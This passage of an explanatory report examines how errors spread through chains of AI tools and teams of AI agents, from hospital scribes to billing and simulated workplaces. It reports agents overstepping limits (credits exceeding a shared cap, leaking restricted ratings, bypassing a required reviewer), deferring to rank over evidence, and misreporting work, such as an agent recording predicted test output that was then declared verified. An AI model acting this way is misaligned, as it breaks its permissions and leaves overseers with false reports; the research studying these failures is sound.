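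A referral should show the doctor the kind of disagreement, both risk scores, the time of the data behind each, and the action each tool recommends. It should go to one named person, with a default action until that person responds. For the woman in the emergency department, the default might be a first dose of an antibiotic that is safe for her kidneys while the doctor decides how much fluid to give. The hospital should also count these referrals, since each one uses part of the doctor's alert budget.

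## Finding errors that pass from one model to the next

When two tools disagree, someone has a reason to look for an error. In a chain, the downstream tool usually has nothing to compare its input with, so a mistake can pass through several tools without any visible disagreement.

### Multiplying the stages

Suppose a chain has five stages, each of which handles 95% of cases correctly. If the stages' errors are independent and any single error ruins the result, then:

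share of cases handled correctly = 0.95^5 ≈ 77%

A chain of five tools that each look reliable would fail on nearly one case in four. This estimate is a useful warning, but real chains can do considerably better or worse.

A chain of models does better when its errors cluster on the same hard cases. Suppose a chain has five stages, 10% of cases are hard, and each stage independently fails on half of the hard cases and none of the others. Each stage is 95% reliable, and the chain gets about 90% of cases right (all the easy ones and 3% of the hard ones). If all five stages failed on exactly the same cases, the chain would be right 95% of the time, and if no two failed on the same case, 75%. Shared errors help a chain because five failures on the same case produce only one wrong result, although they make a vote among models less reliable.

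Later stages can also mask an error or enlarge it. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) staged five medical conversations in Spanish and English and had the interpreter make 20 deliberate mistakes. Of these, 11 reached one AI scribe's notes and 12 reached another's. In one conversation, the clinician advised taking Tylenol every six hours, but the interpreter said every four. Both notes recorded six, presumably because the scribes had picked up the clinician's English, so neither showed that the patient had heard the wrong instruction.

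In another conversation, the clinician asked about bright red blood and about black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding. The interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient said no. Both notes then falsely recorded that the patient had denied having black stools, an error that could lead a later reader to rule out a bleed. Twenty planted errors are too few to give precise rates, which fall to 45% and 55% if false denials like this one do not count as errors passed on. Still, the two examples show why the simple formula fails. It treats each output as right or wrong, so it cannot represent an error that is minor where it begins and serious two stages later.

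Errors can arise even when every model's answer is correct. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), small models solved parts of a problem and a fixed rule joined their answers. To add 1160 and 2245, the rule joined 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105 into 33105. Both sums are correct, but the rule ignored the carried digit, so it did not produce the right answer, 3405. Testing the sums separately would not reveal this error.

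### Adding checks between the stages

Most workflows include some checking, which the formula also leaves out. If a check after each stage repairs 80% of that stage's errors, the error rate per stage falls from 5% to 1%:

share of cases handled correctly = 0.99^5 ≈ 95%

A single check at the end that repaired 80% of the failed cases would do equally well, since 77.4% + (0.8 × 22.6%) is also about 95%. But a check's position affects how many errors it can catch. A doctor who signs a note minutes after the visit remembers the conversation, whereas an insurer's reviewer who sees only the note and the bill cannot know that the patient mentioned a penicillin allergy if the note omits it. A check near the source is therefore more likely to repair 80% of the failed cases, although a tired doctor may still miss too many errors to reach that rate.

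### Where the 74% figure came from

In March 2026, Axios reported an analysis by Kwansub Yun, an AI developer, suggesting that health tools become less reliable when hospitals use them together. The original appears to be a blog post, Yun's *From 97% Model Accuracy to 74% Clinical Reliability*. It follows a breast scan through an imaging device, an AI note-writer and a diagnostic AI, and multiplies one figure for each:

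0.90 × 0.85 × 0.97 ≈ 0.74

Yun took the chain from a LinkedIn post by Claire Hast, a healthcare AI specialist. The 74% was not measured, and Yun warns that the calculation is an illustration that assumes independent errors. The three numbers also describe different things. The imaging and diagnostic figures are sensitivities, which apply only to patients with cancer, while the middle figure is a rough accuracy for notes. An error in a note does not necessarily change how software reads a scan. The diagnostic AI's 97% may already account for some cancers that were hard to see on the images, in which case the multiplication counts those misses twice.

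The post also describes a software gate, built by Yun's company, that blocks a result if the estimated reliability of the whole chain is too low. In its sample log, that estimate is 0.742, but the four values listed beside it multiply to 0.705. One idea worth keeping is to set a minimum for each stage as well as for the product, so that a weak stage is caught even when the others are strong. The 74% is not evidence that combining tools makes them less reliable, although it may well do so, as Bedi and colleagues found with their diagnostic chain.

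### Corrections that make the result worse

Two older experiments show that fixing a faulty stage can make the whole chain worse, for reasons that do not depend on the models used at the time.

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) studied the image-captioning system that produced the caption about the blender on the cake. The second of its three models, a language model, writes captions from the first model's list of words without seeing the picture. The researchers paid online workers to correct each model's output, then ran the rest of the system on the corrected version.

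For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the first model wrongly listed a computer. When workers removed that word, which had been preventing a bigger mistake, the caption got worse. The language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses, so it wrote about a person instead.

Across 1,000 pictures, other workers judged whether the final caption was satisfactory:

| Corrected output | Satisfactory captions |
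|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Word list, objects only | 69.1% |
| Word list, activities only | 57.1% |
| Word list, objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model's captions | 59.3% |
| Final choice of caption | 73.6% |
| All three models | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities by hand didn't help, either alone or in addition to the object corrections. Correcting them alone led to a small drop of seven pictures, which could be chance, but hand corrections should have produced a gain. The language model often could not turn the right verb into a sensible sentence, and produced captions such as "A woman holding an office". Correcting the final choice helped more than correcting the word list, which the system's designers had expected to be the best place to focus their effort.

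The designers might have avoided some of this by retraining the later models on the corrected words. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) showed that retraining is not always enough. It defines a self-defeating improvement as a change that improves an upstream model on its own test but makes a downstream model worse, even after developers retrain it on the new inputs.

To explain how this can happen, they break the downstream model's error into parts. Take four quantities:

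- **A**: the lowest error that any model could achieve on the downstream task.
- **B**: the lowest error possible for a downstream model that has to use this upstream model's output.
- **C**: the lowest error possible for the type of downstream model the developers chose.
- **D**: the error of the downstream model they actually trained.

The avoidable error is then:

D − A = (B − A) + (C − B) + (D − C)

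An upgrade to the upstream model cannot change A, so if D rises, at least one of the three differences must have grown.

B − A is the upstream error. It grows when the upgrade discards information the downstream task needs. For example, a model may get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs alike, which leaves a downstream model with less information for identifying breeds.

C − B is the approximation error. It grows when the new output contains more useful information in a form the downstream model is too simple to use. For example, a model that can only separate groups with a straight line gains nothing from more accurate positions if the true boundary is curved.

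D − C is the estimation error. It grows when a good downstream model exists but the developers have too little data to find it. In one of the researchers' illustrations, the upgrade made the best boundary more complicated, and six training examples were no longer enough to learn it.

When two upstream models feed the same downstream model, B − A has a further component, the compatibility error, which depends on how well the two upstream models work together. Suppose one is right on 80% of cases and the other on 70%, but they fail on different cases. The second model's vendor then releases a version that gives exactly the same answers as the first, so it is also right on 80%. The second model has improved, but it no longer gives the downstream model any information that the first doesn't, and retraining the downstream model cannot restore that information.

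Wu and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a system like one a self-driving car might use. An upstream model estimated distances from a pair of camera images, and separate downstream models used the estimates to find cars and pedestrians. The researchers trained a new distance model that lowered the average error on the standard test from 1.28 to 1.21, then retrained the detectors. They tried two detector designs and scored them by average precision, a measure with a maximum of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the objects with fewer false detections.

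| Detector's task | Design | Old distance model | New distance model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 |
| Cars | Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 |
| Pedestrians | Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 |
| Pedestrians | Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 |

The new distance model was better at close range and worse far away, where most of the cars were. Its long-range errors probably hurt car detection, although a drop of about one point is small. The pedestrian result is more surprising, because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the distance estimates had improved. The researchers suspected that noisier data on distant pedestrians had made training harder. When they trained the pedestrian detectors only on nearby people, the new distance model gave the better score with both detector designs (34.2 against 30.5, and 46.1 against 44.1). For Point-RCNN, however, 34.2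 only matched the original system's score.

A hospital has fewer options than these researchers because it usually cannot retrain a vendor's model. If a vendor announces that a new version of its scribe makes fewer errors, the hospital should treat this as a reason to retest the tools that read the scribe's notes.

### What 150 incidents can and cannot show

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) collects 150 failures in systems built from several AI components and sorts them into 23 types. The types fall into five groups: finding documents (38 failures), generating text (31), using software tools (29), coordinating the components (28) and passing data between them (24).

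A chain of models can fail while every part appears to work. In one company's system, a search tool found documents and a language model wrote answers from them. The search converted documents and questions into lists of numbers and compared them. A scheduled job replaced the model that converted the documents but not the one that converted the questions, so the comparisons became meaningless. The search still returned documents, and the language model still wrote fluent answers. This went on for nine days, until a user complained.

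Silent failures like this one occurred in 51% of the incidents. People took 4.2 days on average to notice them, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In 34% of the incidents, a failure grew as it passed through later components.

These percentages describe the collection. They are not failure rates, because there is no count of how many systems ran without trouble. Of the 150 reports, 97 came from the public records of 12 open-source projects, including frameworks for building chains of agents. The other 53 came from a small number of companies. Each incident had to have a documented cause and to have affected users or triggered an alert to an engineer. These criteria exclude errors that a later stage masked, that nobody noticed or that nobody could explain, so the true share of silent failures may be higher than 51%.

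At least one incident cannot have happened as described. A confidence threshold supposedly changed from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001 when data moved between two programming languages, which made a test for equality fail and dropped 23% of the results. Both languages use a standard number format in which those are the same number, so something else must have caused the failure. This raises doubts about how carefully the researchers checked the other explanations.

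The paper's best-known percentages come from a separate experiment. The researchers built one system with six components, deliberately caused each of the 23 types of failure, and ran each scenario 100 times with and without each defence. One defence was a circuit breaker, which cut off a component after five failures in 30 seconds and sent a prepared fallback response to the next component. Another checked the quality of outputs between components, for instance whether the documents found were similar enough to the question.

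| Defence | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Average number of components that a fault reached | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Output checks | Share of silent failures caught | Not applicable | 73% |
| Separate memory and usage limits for each component | Share of simultaneous requests affected | 78% | 28% |
| Three or more defences together | Minutes to recover | 28.7 | 8.4 |

The "89% reduction" is the fall from 3.8 to 0.4, which means that a fault spread less far, not that there were 89% fewer faults or 89% less harm. The first component still fails, and users get a fallback response for at least 30 seconds. The output checks caught 73% of the planted silent failures, but Paul and Nandy report no false-alarm rate for them. Without one, nobody can judge whether the checks would be tolerable in a busy workflow, since a check that rejected every output would catch 100% of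 failures.

The two defences also suit different failures. A breaker that counts error messages would not have tripped during the nine days of wrong answers, because the software reported no errors. The researchers recommend that breakers also monitor the quality of outputs. Their experiment is good evidence that defences between components can work, but they chose the defences and designed the faults themselves, and they tested only one system with small language models. The recovery times look better than they should because the comparison system lacked even the automatic retries that many companies use, as the researchers acknowledge.

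### From the AI scribe to the insurer

One chain in the four-tool emergency department example extends well beyond the ward. The scribe drafts a note, the doctor signs it, and it enters the woman's record. Other software may then use the record to summarise her stay or estimate her risks. A coder or coding tool turns the record into a bill, and an insurer decides what to pay.

The first stage has the best measurements. Fox and colleagues found a verified failure in 31.3% of notes, or 24.8% without invented identities and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record would usually get right. They also saw a kind of failure that was new to them when two products recorded a treatment as given in one consultation, although the clinician had explicitly retracted the statement. They found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% they cite from *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by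 Ambient Listening Generative AI*, which describes a pilot in which physicians reviewed their own AI-drafted notes. The physicians evaluated only 356 of 7,545 notes, so the agreement is encouraging but not conclusive.

These errors are in drafts, which the doctor is supposed to correct before signing. HCC Buddy's *AI scribe drafts can read more certain than the visit was* (2026), an article on a medical coding blog, describes a University of California, Irvine analysis of 62,811 note sections. Clinicians added words of uncertainty to AI drafts more often than they removed them. These edits are useful, but the analysis covers only the edits clinicians made. To use the 80% repair formula for this chain, a hospital would need to know what share of all errors its doctors catch, and none of these studies measured that.

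Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, measured how often an error passes from one model to the next under artificial conditions. They took 300 hospital records that predate AI scribes and had a language model insert a diagnosis that the record did not mention, worded as unconfirmed. Other models then summarised the hospital stay. The inserted diagnosis reappeared in 2.5% to 31.2% of summaries, depending on the model and the type of diagnosis. It was almost always still described as "possible", so the models rarely made the error worse. Standard measures of summary quality barely changed, so a hospital monitoring only those scores would not notice the error.

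The two models with the highest-rated summaries passed on the most errors, so choosing the best summariser would not have helped. A clinician who reviewed 24 cases thought that only 14 of the insertions were truly unsupported. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the clinician expected five of the seven to cause unnecessary tests or a change in care. The sample deliberately included many cases in which the error had spread, so the seven of 14 cannot be used to estimate how often errors spread.

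Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of AI-written summaries accumulating in a record. When these made up half of the text, the next model's summaries scored about 0.4 to 0.5 points lower for accuracy on a five-point scale than when copied or standard text took up the same space. Rewording copied notes with AI had almost no effect, so the cause was the content of the AI summaries, not their style. The AI summaries made the next summary longer and led it to include more claims that were not in the doctor's own summary.

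The link from notes to risk models is weaker. A 2022 study cited by Liu and colleagues found that repetitive notes made prediction models less accurate, but people had written those notes. No one seems to have measured how errors by AI scribes affect a hospital's sepsis or kidney predictor. Many predictors rely mainly on vital signs and blood results, which would limit the damage. Successful treatment can also distort their data, for reasons unrelated to notes. Smith and Judeh (2026), in *A prebill control plane for record integrity*, call the size of this risk uncertain, although one of them works for a company involved in reviewing hospital documentation and might have been expected to stress it.

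There are also few independent studies of the accuracy of scribes or billing-code tools, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026). It mentions a coding tool that was more than 95% accurate at a five-hospital system, but that figure comes from the developer.

Researchers can see changes in billing. According to the University of California, San Francisco, a study of 1,565 physicians found that those who adopted AI scribes billed 5.8% more work units per week than those who did not. They also saw 2.8% more patients, so roughly half of the increase came from extra visits and the rest from higher billing per visit. In Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*, an analyst at the research company Trilliant Health says that all six health systems the company studied had higher billing intensity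 after announcing AI scribes.

A rise like this has at least two explanations. Scribes may record real work that doctors used to leave out, or they may make patients sound sicker than they are. For instance, US rules for outpatient risk adjustment, which pays more for sicker patients, do not allow a suspected diagnosis to be coded. If a scribe turns "possible heart failure" into "heart failure" and the doctor misses it, the diagnosis becomes billable. This could plausibly explain part of the rise, but none of these studies traced a bill back to a wrong sentence in a note. Hospitals have less reason to search for errors that raise their income.

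At the last stage, the UCSF researchers found "no evidence of increased denials", TechTarget reports. The claims may have been accurate, or the insurers may have missed the errors. Insurers can also respond without denying claims. Advisory Board (2026) describes programmes that look for unusual numbers of expensive visits and pay for them at one level lower, about $50 less per visit on average. This may correct the insurer's total spending, but it leaves any errors in the record and cuts payment for visits that really were complex.

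No published study appears to have followed one error from a scribe's draft to an insurer's decision. Smith and Judeh illustrate the danger with a realistic but invented case, built from several elements, in which the description of a woman's blood clot in the lung is shortened to "Pulmonary embolism. Started on anticoagulation", and later reviewers no longer see how ill she was. Multiplying the error rates measured at separate stages would not substitute for such a study, for the same reasons that Yun's 74% is unreliable.

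### Locating the faulty stage

A hospital can do better for its own chain. The method that Nushi and colleagues used for captions works for any chain whose intermediate outputs people can read and correct:

1. Save the output of every stage, including people's edits, with the time and the version of each tool.
2. Choose a sample of cases that went wrong and some that went right.
3. Rerun the unchanged chain several times to see how much the result varies by itself.
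4. Replace one stage's output with a correct version, rerun everything after it, and judge the final result.
5. Restore the original output and repeat with the next stage.
6. If no single correction is enough, correct two stages at once.

If only one stage is at fault, it is the earliest one whose corrected output fixes the final result. Suppose the kidney predictor gave no alert for the woman in the emergency department, although she takes ibuprofen. The saved outputs are the scribe's draft, the signed note, the medication list that staff copied from it, and the predictor's score. If adding ibuprofen to the draft leads to an alert, the scribe caused the failure. If it doesn't, but adding ibuprofen to the medication list does, the drug was left out somewhere between the draft and the list. If the predictor still gives no alert with a correct list, either the predictor is at fault or ibuprofen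 was never enough to trigger an alert.

The cases that went right are included to reveal harmful corrections, like the one that turned a teddy bear into a person. Repeated runs matter because an effect can be smaller than the normal variation between two runs. Liu and colleagues measured an effect of accumulated AI summaries that was about half as large as that variation, which is too small to detect from a single case.

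Stages carried out by people take more care to rerun. Someone who has not seen the original result should repeat the step, for example by copying the medicines from the corrected note. Even then, a rerun shows only what the tools would have produced, not whether the emergency doctor would have acted on the kidney alert.

A perfect correction also shows the most a repair could achieve, and a real upgrade will achieve less. Nushi and colleagues suggest testing partial corrections as well. Their complete set of corrections for 1,000 pictures cost $1,850. Clinicians' time costs far more, so a hospital would have to start with perhaps a few dozen cases from the link it worries about most.

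The first step is the most likely to fail. GAO warns that some AI scribes may not store recordings or transcripts, and without them nobody can establish what a correct note would have contained. Keeping recordings creates privacy risks, but a hospital could keep them for a small sample of consenting patients and write this into the contract. Smith and Judeh recommend retaining the AI's draft, the later edits and the evidence behind each statement. Reviewers can then sample notes and calculate the share of statements that lack support, counting unclear ones separately.

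A hospital can test its workflow before a failure occurs by planting a known error in a copy of an old record, as Liu and colleagues did, and seeing which stage catches it.

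## Dividing one task among several AI agents

The tools in the emergency department do different jobs, and some became linked only because one happened to read another's output. Developers also deliberately build teams of agents to share a single task, such as researching a company or writing a program. The agents often run the same model and differ only in their instructions, permissions and available information.

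### What each agent sees

A lead agent can split the task, hand out the parts and combine the results. Anthropic's research product works this way. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation that each "subagent" searches in its own context window (the text a model can take into account at once) and condenses its findings for the lead agent. The lead agent therefore receives mostly summaries of what the subagents read.

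Agents can also work as peers, with none of them in charge. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how the AI Village gave its agents a shared goal but separate computers and memory files, and let them communicate through a group chat, email and shared documents. Each agent can read only what the others post.

The simplest arrangement is to run several agents independently and merge their answers at the end. The agents don't have to summarise their work for each other, but they also can't build on each other's discoveries or correct each other's mistakes. Some teams combine arrangements, for example by letting agents that work under a coordinator message each other.

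Every handoff between agents risks losing information, often about how certain something was. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tracked a discount request through 150 runs of a simulated sales team of six agents. In a meeting, a finance manager had said they were personally inclined to support an 18% discount, but the committee that approves discounts had never seen the request. One agent read the meeting transcript, and the rest read only what earlier agents had written. Of the 146 opening summaries that could be assessed, 137 left out the manager's hedge. The customer database had four status values, none of which meant "one manager is inclined to agree", and the decision's status most often first became wrong at that step. When two records disagreed, the agent that merged them chose the more definite version in 41 of 50 runs and never flagged the contradiction. The scope of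 the discount stayed almost unchanged across handoffs.

### Permitted actions that break a shared limit

Suppose a broadband company lets each of its service agents credit a customer up to $40, and caps the total at $100 per customer per quarter. After an outage, the support agent credits $30, the billing agent $35 and the retention agent, whose job is to stop customers leaving, $40. Each credit is within the agent's limit, but:

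30 + 35 + 40 = $105

The connection works again and the customer is satisfied, so a test of whether the agents completed the task would record a success.

Ma and colleagues wrote their framework for cases like this. They start from an operation, here the repeated crediting of one customer, and a property that the operation must preserve, here that the credits total no more than $100. An interaction risk is the possibility of a material violation of such a property to which an interaction contributes. To establish that the failure has happened, an investigator needs four things:

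1. An identifiable point where the agents' work meets. In the example, this is the customer's running total.
2. A contribution from that point. The interaction has to introduce the violation, make it worse, authorise it or let it stand despite a check meant to stop it. No single credit breaks the cap, but together they do.
3. A material effect. The company has paid out $105.
4. Recorded steps that link the interaction to the effect, such as the three entries in the payment log.

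These criteria exclude some failures that happen within a team but don't result from interaction between agents. If one agent credits $120 by itself, it has broken its own limit without any interaction. If an agent invents a figure and another repeats it word for word with the source attached, only the first agent is at fault. The case becomes an interaction failure if a later summary drops the source or a database labels the figure "verified". An error caught in time counts as an anomaly and an interception, not an interaction failure. If the log has too little detail to decide, the case stays unassessed and does not count as safe.

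### Thirteen risks, five simulated workplaces

Ma and colleagues list 13 risks in five families, according to the kind of work the agents are doing.

| Kind of work | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Actions that several agents repeat | Permitted actions add up to a breach; two agents wave through each other's requests; one group keeps taking more than its share of a scarce resource |
| Review and sign-off | Reviewers follow rank instead of evidence; an expert's well-supported objection disappears from the record |
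| Handoffs and records | A claim changes meaning as it moves; decisive evidence never arrives; several confirmations from one source count as independent |
| Delegation | A privileged agent returns information that the requester may not see; every agent assumes that another made a required check; an agent takes a decision reserved for another role or neglects its own duty |
| Choosing who does the work | A confident agent gets work that a better-qualified one should do; agents learn to exaggerate their ability to win work |

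The researchers then built a simulated workplace for one risk from each family and ran each simulation with ten models from seven companies, including GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They ran the repaired versions with a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Simulated work | Failure | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five service agents credit one customer | Permitted credits exceed the cap | 47 of 60 | 0 of 20 |
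| A reviewer assesses a vice-president's wrong explanation of an outage | The official report blames the supplier | 24 of 120 | 0 of 20 |
| Six agents pass on an unapproved discount | The customer's email misstates its status | 38 of 150 | 3 of 20 |
| An assistant asks a specialist agent about a confidential record | Restricted details reach the employee | 70 of 90 | 0 of 20 |
| A coordinator picks a contract reviewer | It bypasses the only reviewer with access to company policy | 149 of 240 | 0 of 20 (no defective contract signed) |

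In the crediting workplace, the cap on total credits was $40, and each agent could pay up to $20 on its own. No software enforced the cap, which appeared only in a handbook that agents had to search for. Looking up earlier payments took time that counted against an agent's targets, and larger credits raised its satisfaction score. In about two-thirds of the runs that exceeded the cap, the agent that crossed it already had the earlier total in view, so not knowing the total explains only part of the result. In one run, the billing agent read that credits had reached $40 and paid another $10, and the next agent read the $50 total and paid $15 more.

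Reviewers blamed the supplier in 20% of runs when the false claim came from a vice-president with power over their staffing and appraisals, but in under 2% when it came from an intern. Much of the difference came from how thoroughly they checked the records. Across all versions of the test, the 42 reviewers who opened none of the relevant records all reached a wrong conclusion, compared with 18.5% of those who opened at least one. A smaller follow-up suggested that power over the reviewer mattered more than job title, but its 48 runs are too few to be sure.

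In the confidential-records workplace, the specialist agents could ask who wanted the information and what that person was allowed to see, but none did. They never revealed anyone's pay, but they revealed performance ratings in 21 of 30 runs about staff, so they seem to have guessed what was sensitive instead of checking permissions. In the contract workplace, relaxing the coordinator's deadline cut wrong choices from 23 of 30 runs to 6.

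These percentages are not estimates for real companies, because the researchers built the workplaces so that the failures could happen and switched off protections that a careful company would have. The finding that no model was safest everywhere applies better to real companies. GPT-5.6 Terra never wrongly blamed the supplier but leaked restricted details in six of nine runs, while Llama 3.3 70B, a much weaker model, leaked them in one of nine.

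### How well the repairs worked

To repair the workflow, an auditing agent read the log of a run without being told which failure to look for, identified where the failure arose and proposed a change. A second agent made the change, a third reviewed it, and the researchers ran the new version on fresh cases. On 100 logs, the auditor detected all 44 target failures. It fully linked 80 of its 81 findings to recorded steps, but the same model did so for only 42 of 87 findings when it was given a short free-text instruction and no required report format.

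The successful repairs moved decisions from the agents to software. The payment software totaled each customer's credits and refused any credit that would push the total over the cap. In the confidential-records workplace, software attached the requester's identity and permitted fields to every request, and rejected requests that lacked them. The discount repair strengthened the check made before each email was sent, but the agents still had no single authoritative record of the decision, and three emails misstated the decision's status.

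The evidence for the results in the table's last column is weaker than it looks. GPT-5.6 Sol was in the original runs only for the crediting workplace, where it broke the cap in two of six, so the other four comparisons change both the workflow and the model. The repaired workflow escalated every contract in the retest, but all of them were defective, so the test doesn't show whether it would still let a sound contract through. An early version of the outage repair blocked reports that had good evidence, and the researchers had to revise it.

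Repairs also exposed other problems. The auditor reported 30 further findings in the 100 repaired runs, and the researchers judged 14 to be real risks outside the original target. In the crediting workplace, finance sometimes refused a credit that one agent had requested, and another agent then paid it under its own authority. The total stayed below the cap, but the refusal had no effect.

### Fourteen ways that agent teams fail

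Ma and colleagues started from rules that a workplace must keep, whereas Cemri and colleagues, in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), started from logs of agent teams that had failed. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), experts in the first version of their study examined 150 tasks in five open-source frameworks (software for building agent teams) and identified 14 kinds of failure. The experts' labels agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A language model then labelled a larger collection, which *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) puts at more than 1,600 logs from seven frameworks.

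| Group | Share of failures | Most common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) |
| Checking the work | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking incompletely or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

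The percentages that *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) presents as results from its own logs match those in Cemri and colleagues' chart, so they should not count as a second confirmation.

An agent working alone can also fail in many of these ways, such as repeating a step, stopping too early or acting against its own reasoning. Failures that plainly require a second agent are rare. Withholding information accounts for 0.8% of failures and ignoring another agent's input for 1.9%. The table is therefore better evidence that early agent systems were unreliable than that dividing the work made them unreliable. The percentages also depend on old models. GPT-4o produced 51 of the 100 logs in a balanced sample that Ma and colleagues drew from the collection.

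Later work has concentrated on how a mistake becomes more trusted as it passes between agents. Ma and colleagues' auditor reported problems in 29 of those 100 logs. In one, an agent could not run a test because a software library was missing, so it wrote down the output it expected. The planning agent mistook the prediction for a real result and declared the repair verified. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) matches two of its cases to Cemri and colleagues' groups. In one, criticism from peers led agents to abandon a correct minority view. In the other, a chain of agents produced a confident probability from weak evidence because no later stage checked it.

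Researchers have also tried to use software to identify the agent and step at fault. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) points out that most of these methods read the log without using a map of which agents could communicate. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a newer list of communication failures, but draws it only from discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so readers can't tell whether the same habits are usually harmless.

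### Which tasks gain from more agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the best controlled comparison of one agent with several. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team, all given the same total computing budget: independent agents, a coordinator with workers, peers who debate, and a hybrid of the last two. The first version covered 180 combinations of model, task and arrangement on four tests, and a revision raised this to 260 on six. The nine models were GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano; Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro; and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5.

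| Test | One agent | Independent agents | Coordinator and workers | Debating peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | about 32% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% | 33.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% | not stated |

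Teams did much better than a single agent in financial analysis, where one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed operations. They did much worse in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A coordinated team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting agent was needed. Across all tests and team arrangements, using a team lowered performance by an average of 0.3%, but this figure hides the large differences between tasks.

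The study's most quoted result is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator. These numbers don't mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often. They are estimates, from the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The success rates printed beside them give a more useful ratio:

independent agents: (100 − 37.0) / (100 − 46.6) ≈ 1.18

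coordinator and workers: (100 − 46.3) / (100 − 46.6) ≈ 1.01

Coordinated agents failed about as often as a single agent, and independent agents about 18% more often. (The success rates behind these figures match the averages for the original four tests, although the revised paper labels them as covering six.) Kim and colleagues also found that factual errors rose by 4.6% with independent agents and fell by an average of 22.7% in arrangements where agents checked one another. Checking seems to help, but much less than the difference between 17.2 and 4.4 would suggest. In this study's independent setup, the software joined the agents' answers together without comparing them, and a vote might have done better.

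Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. They call this their most robust finding, but the coefficient that passes their strictest statistical check is a different one, which shows only that teams do better on tasks where single agents do better. The rule also fits the test results only loosely. Agents debating as peers did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent already scored 62.9%, while adding a coordinator worsened results on command-line tasks, where a single agent scored 34.4%. Whether the parts of a task can be done separately looks like a better guide to when extra agents will help.

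Teams and single agents had equal budgets, but a coordinated team took almost four times as many turns as a single agent (27.7 against 7.2), so each turn had less room for reasoning. A company willing to pay more might see better results from teams. The two newest tests used only 20 tasks each, and all nine models are now old.

There is no general best team size. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents, while debating teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building applications used the least text per agent when they had about eight agents, but text use does not measure the quality of their work.

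### Anthropic's experiments with newer models

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a case in which coordination appears to have helped. The company gave 45 agents a shared forum and the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. A separate agent judged which flaws were real and new. Agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 266, while agents working independently found 21.

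The comparison is uneven because the coordinated agents processed about 27 million tokens (small pieces of text) and the independent ones 6.5 million. The coordinated agents could also look anywhere, while each independent agent was assigned part of the core code, and roughly half of the 266 flaws lay outside that core. Within the core, Anthropic judges the cost per flaw to be similar. The coordinated agents also chose where to search, built tools and specialised, which the independent agents could not do. The two groups had only 12 flaws in common, and the independent agents found nine that the coordinated agents missed. *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent* reports a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.8, with 41 flaws for the coordinated agents, 14 for the independent ones and three in common.

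In that search, one agent's miss did not damage another's work. Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a web game, where each part depends on others. Groups of 80 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 980 with Opus 4.6, but merged few of them because the changes often conflicted. Groups running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged their changes. Assigning roles or making one agent chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

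Groups did worst when the information they needed was split among the agents. Anthropic gave four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were each known to only one agent. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for the other models, which is below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the models could solve the problem, but the groups didn't pool the decisive facts or give them enough weight.

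### Will stronger models fix this?

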